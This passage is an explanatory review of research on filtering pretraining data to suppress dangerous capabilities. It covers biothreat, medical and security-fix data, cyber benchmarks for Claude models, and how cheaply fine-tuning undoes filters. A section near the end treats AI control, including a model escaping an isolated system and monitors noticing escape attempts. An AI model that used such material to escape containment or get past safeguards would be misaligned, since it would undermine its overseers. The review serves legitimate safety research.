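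GLM-5.2, a model from a Chinese developer, produced most of NVIDIA's tuning traces. According to Singhal and colleagues, mid-training for its predecessor, GLM-5, included about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests. A model that copies GLM's repairs may therefore be learning indirectly from those pull requests. The Qwen model trained on Claude's sessions in SWE-smith could also have learned indirectly from pull requests, but Claude's training data is not public.

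Traces can also contain real fixes more directly. An agent working in a project with its full history can find the developer's solution in a later commit and copy it. NVIDIA's team filtered out sessions where this happened, because training on them teaches a model to look up an answer instead of working it out. Kimi-Dev's imitation sessions include the real fix deliberately, and a filter that searches for diffs or commit messages could easily misclassify it as an agent's own work.

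## Attempts to keep a capability out through training, 2025 and 2026

An AI developer who wants a model to be bad at a particular task can remove related text from the pretraining data, or keep that text and not train the model on the task afterwards. Researchers have tested the first approach in controlled experiments, mostly by removing text about biology or medicine. The main evidence about the second approach comes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which was much better than its predecessor at finding software bugs even though Anthropic did not deliberately train it in cybersecurity.

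### Removing text about biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on the same data without documents related to biological threats. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, including a final 50 billion of mid-training. The filtered models reached that total by repeating some of the remaining text.

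The filter used a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology. The simplest version discarded every training document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. For mid-training, the team also tried a version in which a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This lowered the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier needed less than 1% as much computing as the training.

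O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that are related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Many of the questions give away the answer, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each option without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

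Anyone who downloads an open model can try to retrain it on the missing material. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expected the text to be a bigger obstacle than the computing, since the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. Fix commits would not present that obstacle, because anyone can download them.

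Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The team prepared 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily only after reading a particular paper's abstract. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, lowered the scores, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract in the prompt. An agent can also find such text itself, as Claude did in the Ghostscript history.

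Filtering seems to suit some abilities better than others. Two other studies removed toxic text from pretraining, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge. Finding a vulnerability seems to fall between the two. It depends partly on precise facts, such as the column number that SQLite uses for the rowid, and partly on careful reading of code, which a model can practise on almost any software project.

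### A filter that looked better than it was

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the team calculated how much of the model's above-chance ability was left:

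(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

The filter lowered the score by a third, which is the figure that Chen and colleagues emphasise. The drop was only three points, on a test that the unfiltered model could barely do.

The filter caused no significant drop in performance on code, prose or general knowledge. When the team made it more aggressive, performance in chemistry and biology fell most. The code result offers only limited reassurance for software, because the filter targeted weapons rather than anything in code, and the test measured only how well the model predicted code, not whether it could repair it.

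Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test scores can be misleading. They built six kinds of classifier and tested most of them on documents written by a language model. The best one, which prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a description of harmful content, had an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model for a first pass and tried adding Claude as a second check. A model trained on data filtered by both did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data, and filtering with the small classifier alone worked better.

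The team suggests that real web documents differ from the artificial ones in the test. Researchers who trained vulnerability detectors on planted flaws had the same problem with real code. Training a model on the filtered data is expensive, but it may be the only reliable way to judge a filter.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Discarding a whole document wastes useful text if only a few sentences are about the unwanted subject, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, a closely related subject. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to learn much that is really dangerous.

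The researchers labelled the tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. They found 600 features in one of Google's Gemma models that respond to medical text. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. Running Gemma on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier on a labelled sample and used that instead.

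In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. If *mₜ* is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, the loss is:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Muennighoff and colleagues had used the same method, calculating the loss only on the corrected code. In a stricter version, Rathi and Radford also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, which kept the original token out of the model's input.

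They measured the effect as a slowdown in computing. If a filtered model trained with an amount of computing *C*, and an unfiltered model needs only *C′* to predict medical text equally well, then:

slowdown = C / C′

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with the stricter form of token filtering. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its biology scores fell slightly, and its scores in other subjects did not change noticeably. Rathi and Radford also varied the strength of both filters at an intermediate model size, and token filtering consistently did less harm to biology for the same loss of ability in medicine.

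Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse, because a capable enough model could learn from the few examples that a filter misses or from examples in its prompt.

Rathi and Radford also found that even a small increase in labeling errors, which they introduced by flipping labels at random, made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this also harms the model's ability in other subjects. The classifier identifies text about medicine, which may not be the text that most improves a model's medical ability. Rathi and Radford consider filtering hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, but they still prefer it to safeguards added later, which are easier to remove.

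### What the nearest subject loses

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) has the clearest figures on how removing one subject from the training data affects a closely related one. Glarou and Jaggi also removed medicine and tracked biology, using models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. Their document filter removed the most heavily medical 20% of the corpus.

Their own method adds a second step to the filter. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step on the most medical of the discarded documents, in the direction that makes its predictions worse. In outline, with θ for the weights and η for the step size, the two kinds of step are:

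ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the loss on kept text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + *c*η × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

Here *c* sets how strong the suppression is. Glarou and Jaggi compared this method with token filtering and with RMU, which disrupts a trained model's internal representation of an unwanted subject.

The table shows their largest models. Each loss is given as the increase over the loss of a model trained on the full corpus. A higher loss means the model gives the correct answers to test questions a lower probability. The last column shows how much medical text a filtered model needs in fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one.

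| Method | Loss on medical questions | Loss on biology questions | Biology increase ÷ medical increase | Text needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.35 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.33 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 0.14 | 2.09 million tokens |

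Ordinary document filtering hurt performance in biology about a third as much as in medicine, and it raised the loss on general questions by only 0.03. The harm outside medicine was concentrated in biology, the subject that shares the most with medicine, and a broad test of general ability would not have detected the harm.

Token filtering raised biology loss by about the same proportion. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the two filters at equal levels of medical loss. A document filter strong enough to raise medical loss by three might raise biology loss by more than one. Still, based on the table, more precise filtering does not seem to prevent the increase in biology loss, perhaps because models learn some biology from medical text.

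Suppression had the best ratio, but Glarou and Jaggi tested it only on medicine and pretrained each model only once. Suppression could also be riskier than filtering, because the model trains against any useful document that the classifier wrongly flags.

All four methods were easy to undo in absolute terms. Even with suppression, recovery took text equal to only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These figures look far worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions, and a model can probably get much better at predicting medical papers just by learning their vocabulary and layout. In longer attacks by Glarou and Jaggi, the suppressed model soon predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one but remained worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

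Removing one subject from the training data does not always harm performance on related ones. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn to predict the sequence of building blocks in a protein. They filtered viral proteins out of the training data and trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to predict the effects of mutations. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the damage was to a single family, the retroviruses.

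Training on viral proteins apparently adds little to what a model can learn about other proteins from other data, whereas medical documents contain a lot of biology. Filtering out an unwanted subject thus seems to weaken a model more on the subject the developer wants to keep when the two share more. Finding a bug and repairing it probably share at least as much as medicine and biology do.

### Experiments with security data

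No published experiment appears to have removed fix commits from pretraining and then tested how well the model finds bugs. The closest experiment is in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), which includes cybersecurity among several subjects with both good and bad uses. Its method keeps this material in the training data but directs what the model learns from each subject into a separate module. A developer could then give the public a version without the cybersecurity module and give trusted users the complete model. The main model has about 800 million parameters, and each module adds 49 million.

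The security data in that experiment consists of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. The experiment controls for the possibility that a model improves on these papers merely by learning their format. Unlike commits, the papers describe kinds of attack in prose and contain few examples of the same code before and after a fix. Labels apply to whole datasets, so a harmless paper about scheduling tasks in an operating system goes into the security module along with papers about attacks.

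*SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning (making a trained model forget chosen material), offers some evidence about where security knowledge comes from. Unlearning studies often use WMDP-Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, along with a collection of documents for the model to forget. A keyword search suggested that the documents covered 46% of the questions. But only one of five matches the researchers checked was genuine, and they estimated the true share at roughly 10% to 15%.

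This would explain why methods that target the documents, including the paper's own, lower the WMDP-Cyber score by only three to five points. RMU lowers it much further but also damages answers to questions the documents never covered. Five matches are a very small sample, but if the estimate is right, most of the ability the test measures comes from outside the security documents, probably from general knowledge of computing. Removing those documents would then leave most of that ability in place.

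*On excluding dangerous information from training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more optimistic. It proposes removing examples of specific vulnerabilities, including everything in the CVE catalogue, and argues that a classifier for offensive security information should be easy to build. That may be true for articles that explain an attack, but a silent fix contains no such explanation.

### Opus 4.7 and an undisclosed method

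In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had offered only to a limited group because of the model's cybersecurity skills. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* states that during training the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cybersecurity skills, meaning to lower them without lowering others. It does not describe the method, which could have been filtering pretraining data, leaving out certain tasks in later training, penalising certain answers or something else.

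Opus 4.7 was better at software engineering than Opus 4.6 and weaker at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview. These results are consistent with the efforts having worked, but they don't show that they did, because Opus 4.7 was also less capable in general than Mythos Preview and would probably have been weaker at cybersecurity anyway. Anthropic's announcement doesn't compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without these efforts, which would be needed to measure their effect.

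Besides training, the company added safeguards that detect and block prohibited requests. Such safeguards limit what users can do with a skill but do not remove it from the model. The company also invited security professionals to apply for access for legitimate work.

### Opus 5 without targeted training

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and any skill it has in that area probably comes from general improvements. This differs from filtering because Anthropic left out a kind of training and did not report removing any security data.

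One of the company's tests, named after Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz, uses about 830 of the service's entry points in 228 open-source projects. An entry point is a small piece of code that passes an input to the program under test. The model receives an entry point and must find a vulnerability without hints, then develop an attack. It scores 0.2 for a crash caused by a memory error, more for greater control over the program's memory, and 1.0 for a full exploit, which means taking control of what the program executes next.

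Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of the targets, about twice the rate of the previous model, Opus 4.8, and almost the same rate as Claude Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model. But Opus 5 completed only four full exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. The table includes three other tests from the system card.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
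| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but not at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz results support this, but both models score on about 80% of targets, which may be the limit of what the test can measure. If so, the test would hide any real difference between them.

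The company draws the same conclusion from its Firefox test, but the evidence there is weaker. Each attempt starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and a model can earn partial credit without finding anything new, so the test mainly measures exploitation.

ExploitBench gives the model even more information. For each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, it provides a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it. The model must work backwards from the patch in its prompt to an attack. Given the same patches, Opus 4.8 completed two full exploits and Opus 5 completed 99. The patches were evidently far more useful to the newer model, but the test has no version without them to show how much they contributed.

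CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack. The UK AI Security Institute ran similar simulations with early versions of Opus 5 and found a smaller gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. In one simulation, Opus 5 completed an attack on a company's network in eight of ten attempts. The institute judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small networks with weak security.

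### How much the choice of training explains

The results show that a model can become much better at finding bugs without deliberate training in cybersecurity, so leaving out such training is not a dependable way to keep that ability out of a model that is improving at other things. Opus 5 made some of its largest gains in agentic coding, which involves many of the same skills as finding bugs, such as tracing how a value moves through a program and running code to test a theory.

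It is less clear whether leaving out targeted security training limited Opus 5's ability to write exploits. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would fit that explanation, since writing an exploit requires specialised techniques that ordinary programming seldom uses. But Mythos 5 may be the stronger model overall, and the system card does not describe how its security training differed. Opus 5 also completed six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, so exploitation improved a great deal even without targeted training. A fair test would compare two versions of Opus 5 that differed only in whether they had trained on security tasks.

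Opus 5's results do not show that a model can learn to find bugs without fix commits. The system card describes the training data only in general terms, as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It mentions that the company used deduplication and classification to clean and filter the data, but not what the company removed. The pretraining data could therefore include millions of commits, some of them security fixes. Later training could also have used real security fixes to teach program repair, since such repair tasks need not count as cybersecurity tasks. Synthetic data could also contain lessons from fixes, as agent traces do.

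Anthropic was not trying to keep this skill from users. Opus 5's safeguards allow anyone to search source code for vulnerabilities, which the company regards as a normal part of writing secure software. They block the same search in compiled programs without source code, because attackers are more likely to need that kind of search. Opus 5 can therefore help Calder look for other overflows in her photo viewer, and it can also help a stranger who has downloaded the source code.

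## What filtering fix histories would remove, and what it would cost

Opus 5 became much better at finding bugs without deliberate training in cybersecurity. A developer who wanted to limit that ability might therefore try to remove security fixes from the fix histories in the pretraining data. Identifying them would be hard because many are silent and people disagree about what counts as a security fix.

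### Why developers leave security out of the message

One reason is to give users time to update. On a security mailing list in 2022, Sam James asked for Linux commit messages to mention CVE identifiers, or at least the effect on security, because problems were hard to track otherwise. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2022), a member of the kernel's security team, replied that this would defeat the team's purpose of getting a fix into the public code before revealing that it concerned security. Nobody can add the information to the commit later, because Git's history is permanent.

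The Linux kernel has a written policy to the same effect. According to *Security bugs*, in the kernel documentation, the security team may delay a fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The team does not publish the original report, any exploit or the CVE information with the fix unless the person who reported the bug agrees.

*Linux Kernel Security Demystified* (Kroah-Hartman, 2023) quotes emails from 2008 in which Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused on principle to label security fixes. He argued that labels mislead people into thinking that unlabeled fixes matter less, when any of them might also close a security hole.

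Often the person writing a fix doesn't know that it closes a vulnerability. According to Kroah-Hartman's slides, the kernel gets at least one security fix a week, and many look like any other bug fix until someone recognises their importance years later. A filter based on CVE records will miss these fixes until someone recognises them, though it can eventually catch a fix whose author kept quiet about the vulnerability for a few weeks.

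Other projects have silent fixes too. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Code Change Intention, Development Artifact and History Vulnerability*, describe a Java project's commit titled "Polishing and minor refactoring" that changed 164 lines, two of which fixed a vulnerability. Another commit, with the message "fixed #2475", adds a short condition to a C file. The explanation that the old code could read out of bounds and crash appears only in issue 2475.

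### Where the Linux team draws the line

Kernel developers began assigning their own CVE identifiers in February 2024, and they assign a great many. *CVEs*, also in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable because every other program on a computer depends on the kernel, and that often nobody can see how at the time of the fix. The team therefore prefers to be "overly cautious" in assigning identifiers.

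According to the same page, the team assigns a CVE number to any bug fix it identifies. Jones (2024), a member of the team, warns in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* against reading this literally, and says that a repair to a broken LED driver, for example, would not qualify. But the team does not try to pick out severe flaws, because a flaw that attackers cannot reach on one device may be easy to exploit on another.

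Kroah-Hartman describes how Linux kernel fixes currently get CVE identifiers in *Linux CVE assignment process* (2026). Three people review every commit that goes into a stable kernel release. One reads the patches in an email program, one checks the answers of several language models, and one combines text searches with manual review. A commit gets an identifier if at least two of them vote for it. Qualifying fixes include those for crashes that a user can trigger, memory leaks, and incorrect boundary checks on buffers. Calder's fix would qualify if the photo viewer were part of the kernel.

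Fixes for data corruption do not count because they fall outside the official definition of a vulnerability, though Kroah-Hartman thinks they should. Two years earlier, Jones had listed data corruption among the bugs to look for, so even a team of three has not always described what counts consistently.

The team defines security fixes broadly. Jones counted 863 identifiers for 16,514 commits, or about 5%, but those commits included new features as well as fixes. In 2026 the team was issuing about 60 identifiers a week from roughly 30 bug fixes a day, which suggests that it now counts nearly three in ten kernel fixes as security fixes.

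Part of a filter would be easy to build because each of these records identifies the commit that fixed the flaw, which a program could look up and delete. The program would also have to delete copies of the fix, since maintainers apply it to older versions of the kernel as separate commits. The kernel had six long-term versions in 2023.

### How well models recognise a security fix

The developer would need a classifier for everything without a reliable record. Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to Agents*, tested several on PatchDB, a collection of about 12,000 security patches and 23,000 others. They gave language models either the diff alone or the diff with extra information, and built a simple agent that could request details of the diff and the commit message. They also tested three older systems for comparison, two of which they had to adapt to give yes-or-no answers.

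Han and colleagues report precision and F1, from which recall follows:

recall = (F1 × precision) / (2 × precision − F1)

The recall figures in this table come from that formula.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Other patches wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchFinder | 75% | 94% | 45.9% |
| VCMatch | 83% | 78% | 32.7% |
| RepoSPD | 83% | 58% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o, diff only | 86% | 53% | 20.7% |
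| GPT-5, diff only | 73% | 40% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o agent | 86% | 41% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 agent | 87% | 31% | 9.6% |

PatchFinder and VCMatch caught the most security fixes, but they also flagged far more non-security patches than the other methods did. The agents raised fewer false alarms largely because they flagged fewer patches of both kinds.

The GPT-4o agent's 86% precision, which Han and colleagues emphasise, depends on how common security fixes are among the patches tested. The published figures imply that they made up more than half of the test set. In a history where only 2% of patches are security fixes, the same agent's precision would be below 6%.

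PatchFinder's high recall may not carry over to silent fixes either, because its original task was to match a known CVE description to the right commit, and a silent fix may have no description to match.

The language models were probably more capable than these scores suggest. Han and colleagues limited each answer to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and the agent could not open other files or run the program. Even when given the CVE identifier and weakness type, where they existed, GPT-5 caught only about 46% of the security fixes. The strongest models of late 2026 would very likely do better, but running one on every commit in a training corpus would be expensive.

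More context helps classifiers identify security fixes. Yang and colleagues tested classifiers on 1,689 security fixes from after 2023, and the older systems found between 6% and 26% of them. Their own system, LLM4VFD, uses a language model to summarise a commit's changes, purpose and consequences. It also adds any linked issue or pull request and retrieves similar past security fixes. Its F1 was 68% to 145% higher than the best older system's, depending on the language model, and each source of information contributed.

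An example from the LLM4VFD paper shows why past fixes are useful. A commit stops a JavaScript function from changing a property called `prototype`, which looks like a routine precaution. An earlier security fix had added a check to the same function for `__proto__`, a property that attackers can misuse in much the same way. LLM4VFD can recognise the new fix because it resembles the old one, which is close to variant analysis. A developer who wants to train a model that is not good at recognising flaws may therefore need another model that is, to filter the training data.

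All 1,689 fixes came from the US National Vulnerability Database, so somebody had eventually identified each one. Recall on fixes that nobody has identified is unknown and probably lower.

### What the filter would take out

Suppose a corpus has 10 million fix commits, of which 2% are security fixes. Suppose also that a filter catches 90% of the security fixes and wrongly removes 5% of the other commits, which would make it better than any classifier in the table above.

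| | Security fixes | Ordinary fixes |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 200,000 | 9,800,000 |
| Removed | 180,000 | 490,000 |
| Left | 20,000 | 9,310,000 |

Nearly three-quarters of the commits the filter removes are harmless, but 95% of the ordinary fixes remain, which leaves plenty of material for learning repair.

At the GPT-4o agent's measured rates, the filter would remove only 83,000 security fixes, along with 1.4 million ordinary bug fixes. At PatchFinder's rates, it would remove 188,000 security fixes and 4.5 million ordinary ones, almost half of the training data for program repair.

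The definition of a security fix can matter more than the classifier. If 29% of the commits counted as security fixes, as the Linux figures suggest, the original filter would remove 2.6 million security fixes and 355,000 other fixes. Most of these deletions would be correct by the Linux team's standard, but the corpus would lose about 30% of its fixes and still contain 290,000 security fixes.

The 5% error rate is also an average. A classifier is most likely to make mistakes on fixes that resemble security fixes, such as a new size check in code that reads only trusted files. Suppose 500,000 of the ordinary fixes are of this kind and the filter removes 300,000 of them, or 60%. It could remove 2% of the other ordinary fixes and still have an overall error rate of 5%. The training data for repair would then lose more than half of its harmless examples of one common type of bug.

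Those mistakes would also make the filter more effective, because a model can learn the same thing from a harmless size-check fix as from Calder's. A perfect classifier would leave all 500,000 in the corpus, and the model could learn from them what a missing check looks like.

Even 20,000 remaining security fixes may be enough for a large model to learn a pattern in code. The experiments on medical text suggest that a small increase in labelling errors can greatly weaken a filter, but they do not show how many fixes a model needs.

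### Three cuts

The developer could remove labelled security fixes, remove all fix commits and pull requests, or keep the code changes and remove only the words that explain the flaw. The table shows what would happen to the lesson of Calder's fix in each case, assuming the filter works exactly as intended.

| Material | Labelled security fixes removed | All fixes and pull requests removed | Explanations removed |
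|---|---|---|---|
| Calder's diff | Removed if labelled | Removed | Kept |
| Her diagnosis | Removed if labelled | Removed | Removed |
| Ordinary fixes that add a size check | Kept | Removed | Diffs kept |
| `label.c` in releases before and after the fix | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Her test, in later releases | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Articles and manuals about overflows | Kept | Kept | Kept |

What follows about the effects of each cut on repair is mostly inference from experiments that had other aims.

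Of the possible cuts, removing labelled security fixes would probably harm program repair the least. Most fixes would remain, including thousands of examples of correcting wrong calculations and missing null checks. The model would mainly get worse at repairing vulnerabilities, much as filtering out medicine did most of its unintended damage in biology. This loss matters because vulnerabilities are the bugs that users most need developers to fix quickly.

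The cut would probably also limit the search for vulnerabilities the least, because the corpus would still have the silent fixes and the ordinary fixes with the same pattern. The need to check a length before copying is one of the best-known rules in C programming, and MITRE's entry on out-of-bounds writes explains it with faulty code. The cut would have more effect on knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, such as an unwritten assumption in one part of the kernel that developers have broken several times.

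**All fix commits and pull requests.** The simplest way to remove these would be to leave out all commit data. The developer would then no longer have to recognise silent fixes, where a message such as "tidy up length check" may not even identify the change as a fix.

It is uncertain how much filtering would hurt program repair, because the training experiments disagree. Pull requests helped one model a great deal, but NVIDIA's mixture of pull requests and other natural data barely helped a stronger model that had much more tuning. A developer might recover most of the lost repair ability by training on good agent traces and planted bugs. But those substitutes could also teach the model to find vulnerabilities. If a program plants a bug by deleting a size check, a model that learns to restore the check also learns to notice that it is missing. The developer would have to exclude such tasks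 from reinforcement learning as well as from pretraining, and then the model would get little practice at repairing overflows.

Successive releases would still contain both versions of `label.c`, but are a weaker source than a fix pair. The two versions may be in unrelated documents, with nothing to connect them or show which came later. Model developers also often remove near-duplicate files from training data, so only one version might remain. The test is a more direct source because it shows that `read_label()` must reject a length of 32, and a model also given the code with the 32-byte array could work out why.

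**Only the explanations.** After this cut, Calder's message might look like this:

```
label: [removed]

[removed]

Return an error for such files, as we already do for empty labels.

Fixes: e93b12d07f64 ("label: read labels from image files")
```

If a filter removed only the explanation of a fix, the diff would still show the new condition, and the name `test_label_too_long` would still reveal the problem. The filter would have to alter code to hide the problem. A capable model could also reconstruct the explanation, as the models in KNighter and BugStone did when they turned fixes into descriptions of a bug pattern.

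The removed text would help with repair. When Zhu and colleagues left the linked issues out of their pull requests, their model solved slightly fewer problems. But the text also helps with finding variants of a bug. In the BugStone experiments, all six models recognised similar bugs more often from a one-sentence rule than from the fix behind it. Removing the text would therefore take away the part of the commit that is easiest to apply elsewhere and make repair somewhat worse, but a strong model could write that part again from what was left.

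A milder filter would keep the explanation in the commit message but not train the model to predict it. The model would still learn to write the new code from the old code and the message, but it would get less direct practice at describing a flaw from the old code alone, which is closer to finding one. A similar change barely reduced the repair performance of Muennighoff and colleagues' model, but they did not test whether it had become worse at finding bugs.

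### One skill or two

Those who consider finding and fixing flaws a single skill can start from the fact that nobody can correct a flaw without locating it. If a bug report does not name the faulty line, then:

P(repair) = P(find) × P(correct | found)

Suppose a model finds the cause of 60% of reported bugs and corrects 80% of those, so it repairs 48%. If filtering lowers the share of bugs whose cause it finds to 40%, and it still corrects 80% of those, it repairs only 32%. Much of the work in SWE-bench is finding the faulty code, so anything that made a model generally worse at this would lower its repair score.

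A security flaw also doesn't have to look different from any other bug. In a photo viewer that opened only its own files, the missing check would be an ordinary bug, and Calder would correct it in the same way. No filter could remove the knowledge needed for the security flaw and keep the knowledge needed for the ordinary bug. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, likewise notes that when a model identifies a weakness, an attacker can exploit it and a defender can patch it.

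Opus 5 is the best evidence for this view, since its ability to find bugs rose along with its general programming ability.

The case for a partial separation is that a repair usually begins with a symptom, which the equation omits. The symptom might be a crash log, a failing test or a user's complaint. Calder, for example, might receive the report "crashes on long labels", along with the image that caused the crash. Someone searching for an unknown vulnerability has the whole program and no symptom. A filter would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered P(find | no report) much more than P(find | report).

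To take an example with invented numbers, filtering might reduce a model's success at finding bugs from 30% to 10% without a report, and from 80% to 75% with one. If the model corrected 90% of the bugs it found, its repair rate for reported bugs would fall from 72% to 67.5%. Such a result is possible even if finding bugs without a report and repairing reported bugs require mostly the same skills.

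In an online discussion of *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, who led its experiments on biology, wanted to find out how much offensive security knowledge a filter could remove without harming other software engineering skills. O'Brien expected this to be difficult, but had also expected filtering biology to be difficult.

O'Brien's main reason was AI control, the study of safeguards that should work even if a model tries to get around them. Many of these safeguards depend on computer security, such as an isolated system meant to contain the model. A model that knew less about security would find it harder to escape. A filter could therefore be useful for control even if it didn't stop a determined human attacker, and even a moderate reduction in the model's security knowledge might give the people monitoring it more time to notice an escape attempt.

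A developer might do better to start by filtering exploit write-ups and leave commits alone, which would probably harm program repair much less than filtering fix histories. Fix histories contain many examples of flaws but few working attacks. Torvalds wanted exploits to go to a private list, and the kernel's policy keeps them confidential unless the reporter agrees to release them. Detailed accounts of how to turn a memory error into control of a computer are more common in security research. Opus 5 also lagged behind Mythos 5 more clearly in writing exploits than in finding flaws, which hints that exploitation may be easier to separate from ordinary programming.

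### When the agent can read the history

The commits remain public even if the developer removes them from the training data. An agent with a copy of a project can search its history, as Claude did with Ghostscript, and read any fix in full.

Earlier experiments support this objection. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use an abstract in the prompt, and every model in the BugStone tests was much better at recognising a similar bug when given one past fix.

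Silent fixes also hinder a filter more than they hinder an agent looking for a seed commit. In a project with 10,000 fix commits, 200 of them security fixes, a filter with the GPT-4o agent's error rates would flag 83 of the security fixes and about 1,400 other commits. The filter would fail, because 117 security fixes would remain. The searching agent needs only one good example. About one in 18 of the flagged commits would be a security fix, and the agent could read 18 diffs in a few minutes. The seed doesn't have to be a security fix either; Big Sleep, for example, found the SQLite flaw from a change to the query planner.

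But an agent needs some prior knowledge to use what it reads. The two smallest models in the BugStone tests gained the least from the example, and Opus 5 made far better use of the patches in ExploitBench than Opus 4.8 did. A filter could make the fix history less useful to an agent if part of that knowledge comes from training on fixes, but it would have little effect if the knowledge comes from general programming.

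To test the objection that reading past fixes can make up for not training on them, a developer could run a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same projects, each with and without the Git history. The objection would hold if both models found about as many flaws when they had the history, but not if the filtered model still found far fewer.

A project's commit history is also less useful in some searches. Proprietary products usually have no public commits, although an attacker can compare two released versions. A new project has few past fixes, and an old one may have none that resemble the flaw an agent is looking for. Reading the history also takes time and money on every run, whereas a model can immediately apply a pattern it learned in training to any program. Filtering fix histories out of the training data might therefore slow down searches across thousands of projects, even if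 it did little to stop a careful search of one.

The objection is weakest for AI control. A developer who runs a model in an isolated system can leave out an internet connection and the source code and fix history of the software that confines the model. The model would then have to rely on what it had learned in training, which a filter can change.

### Limits on use

A developer can also leave the ability in the model and restrict its use. The Frontier Model Forum lists several ways to do this, including training the model to refuse certain requests, using classifiers to check requests and answers, monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns, and reserving some abilities for approved users. It calls methods that remove offensive cyber abilities by changing a model's weights or training "still largely experimental".

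Anthropic used several of these limits for Opus 5 in July 2026. A small classifier called a probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation. If it detects a possible cyberattack, a separate language model checks the conversation, and the decision to block it depends on both results. Security professionals can apply for an exemption for work such as vulnerability research, and companies can apply for one to do penetration testing, which means attacking their own systems to find weaknesses.

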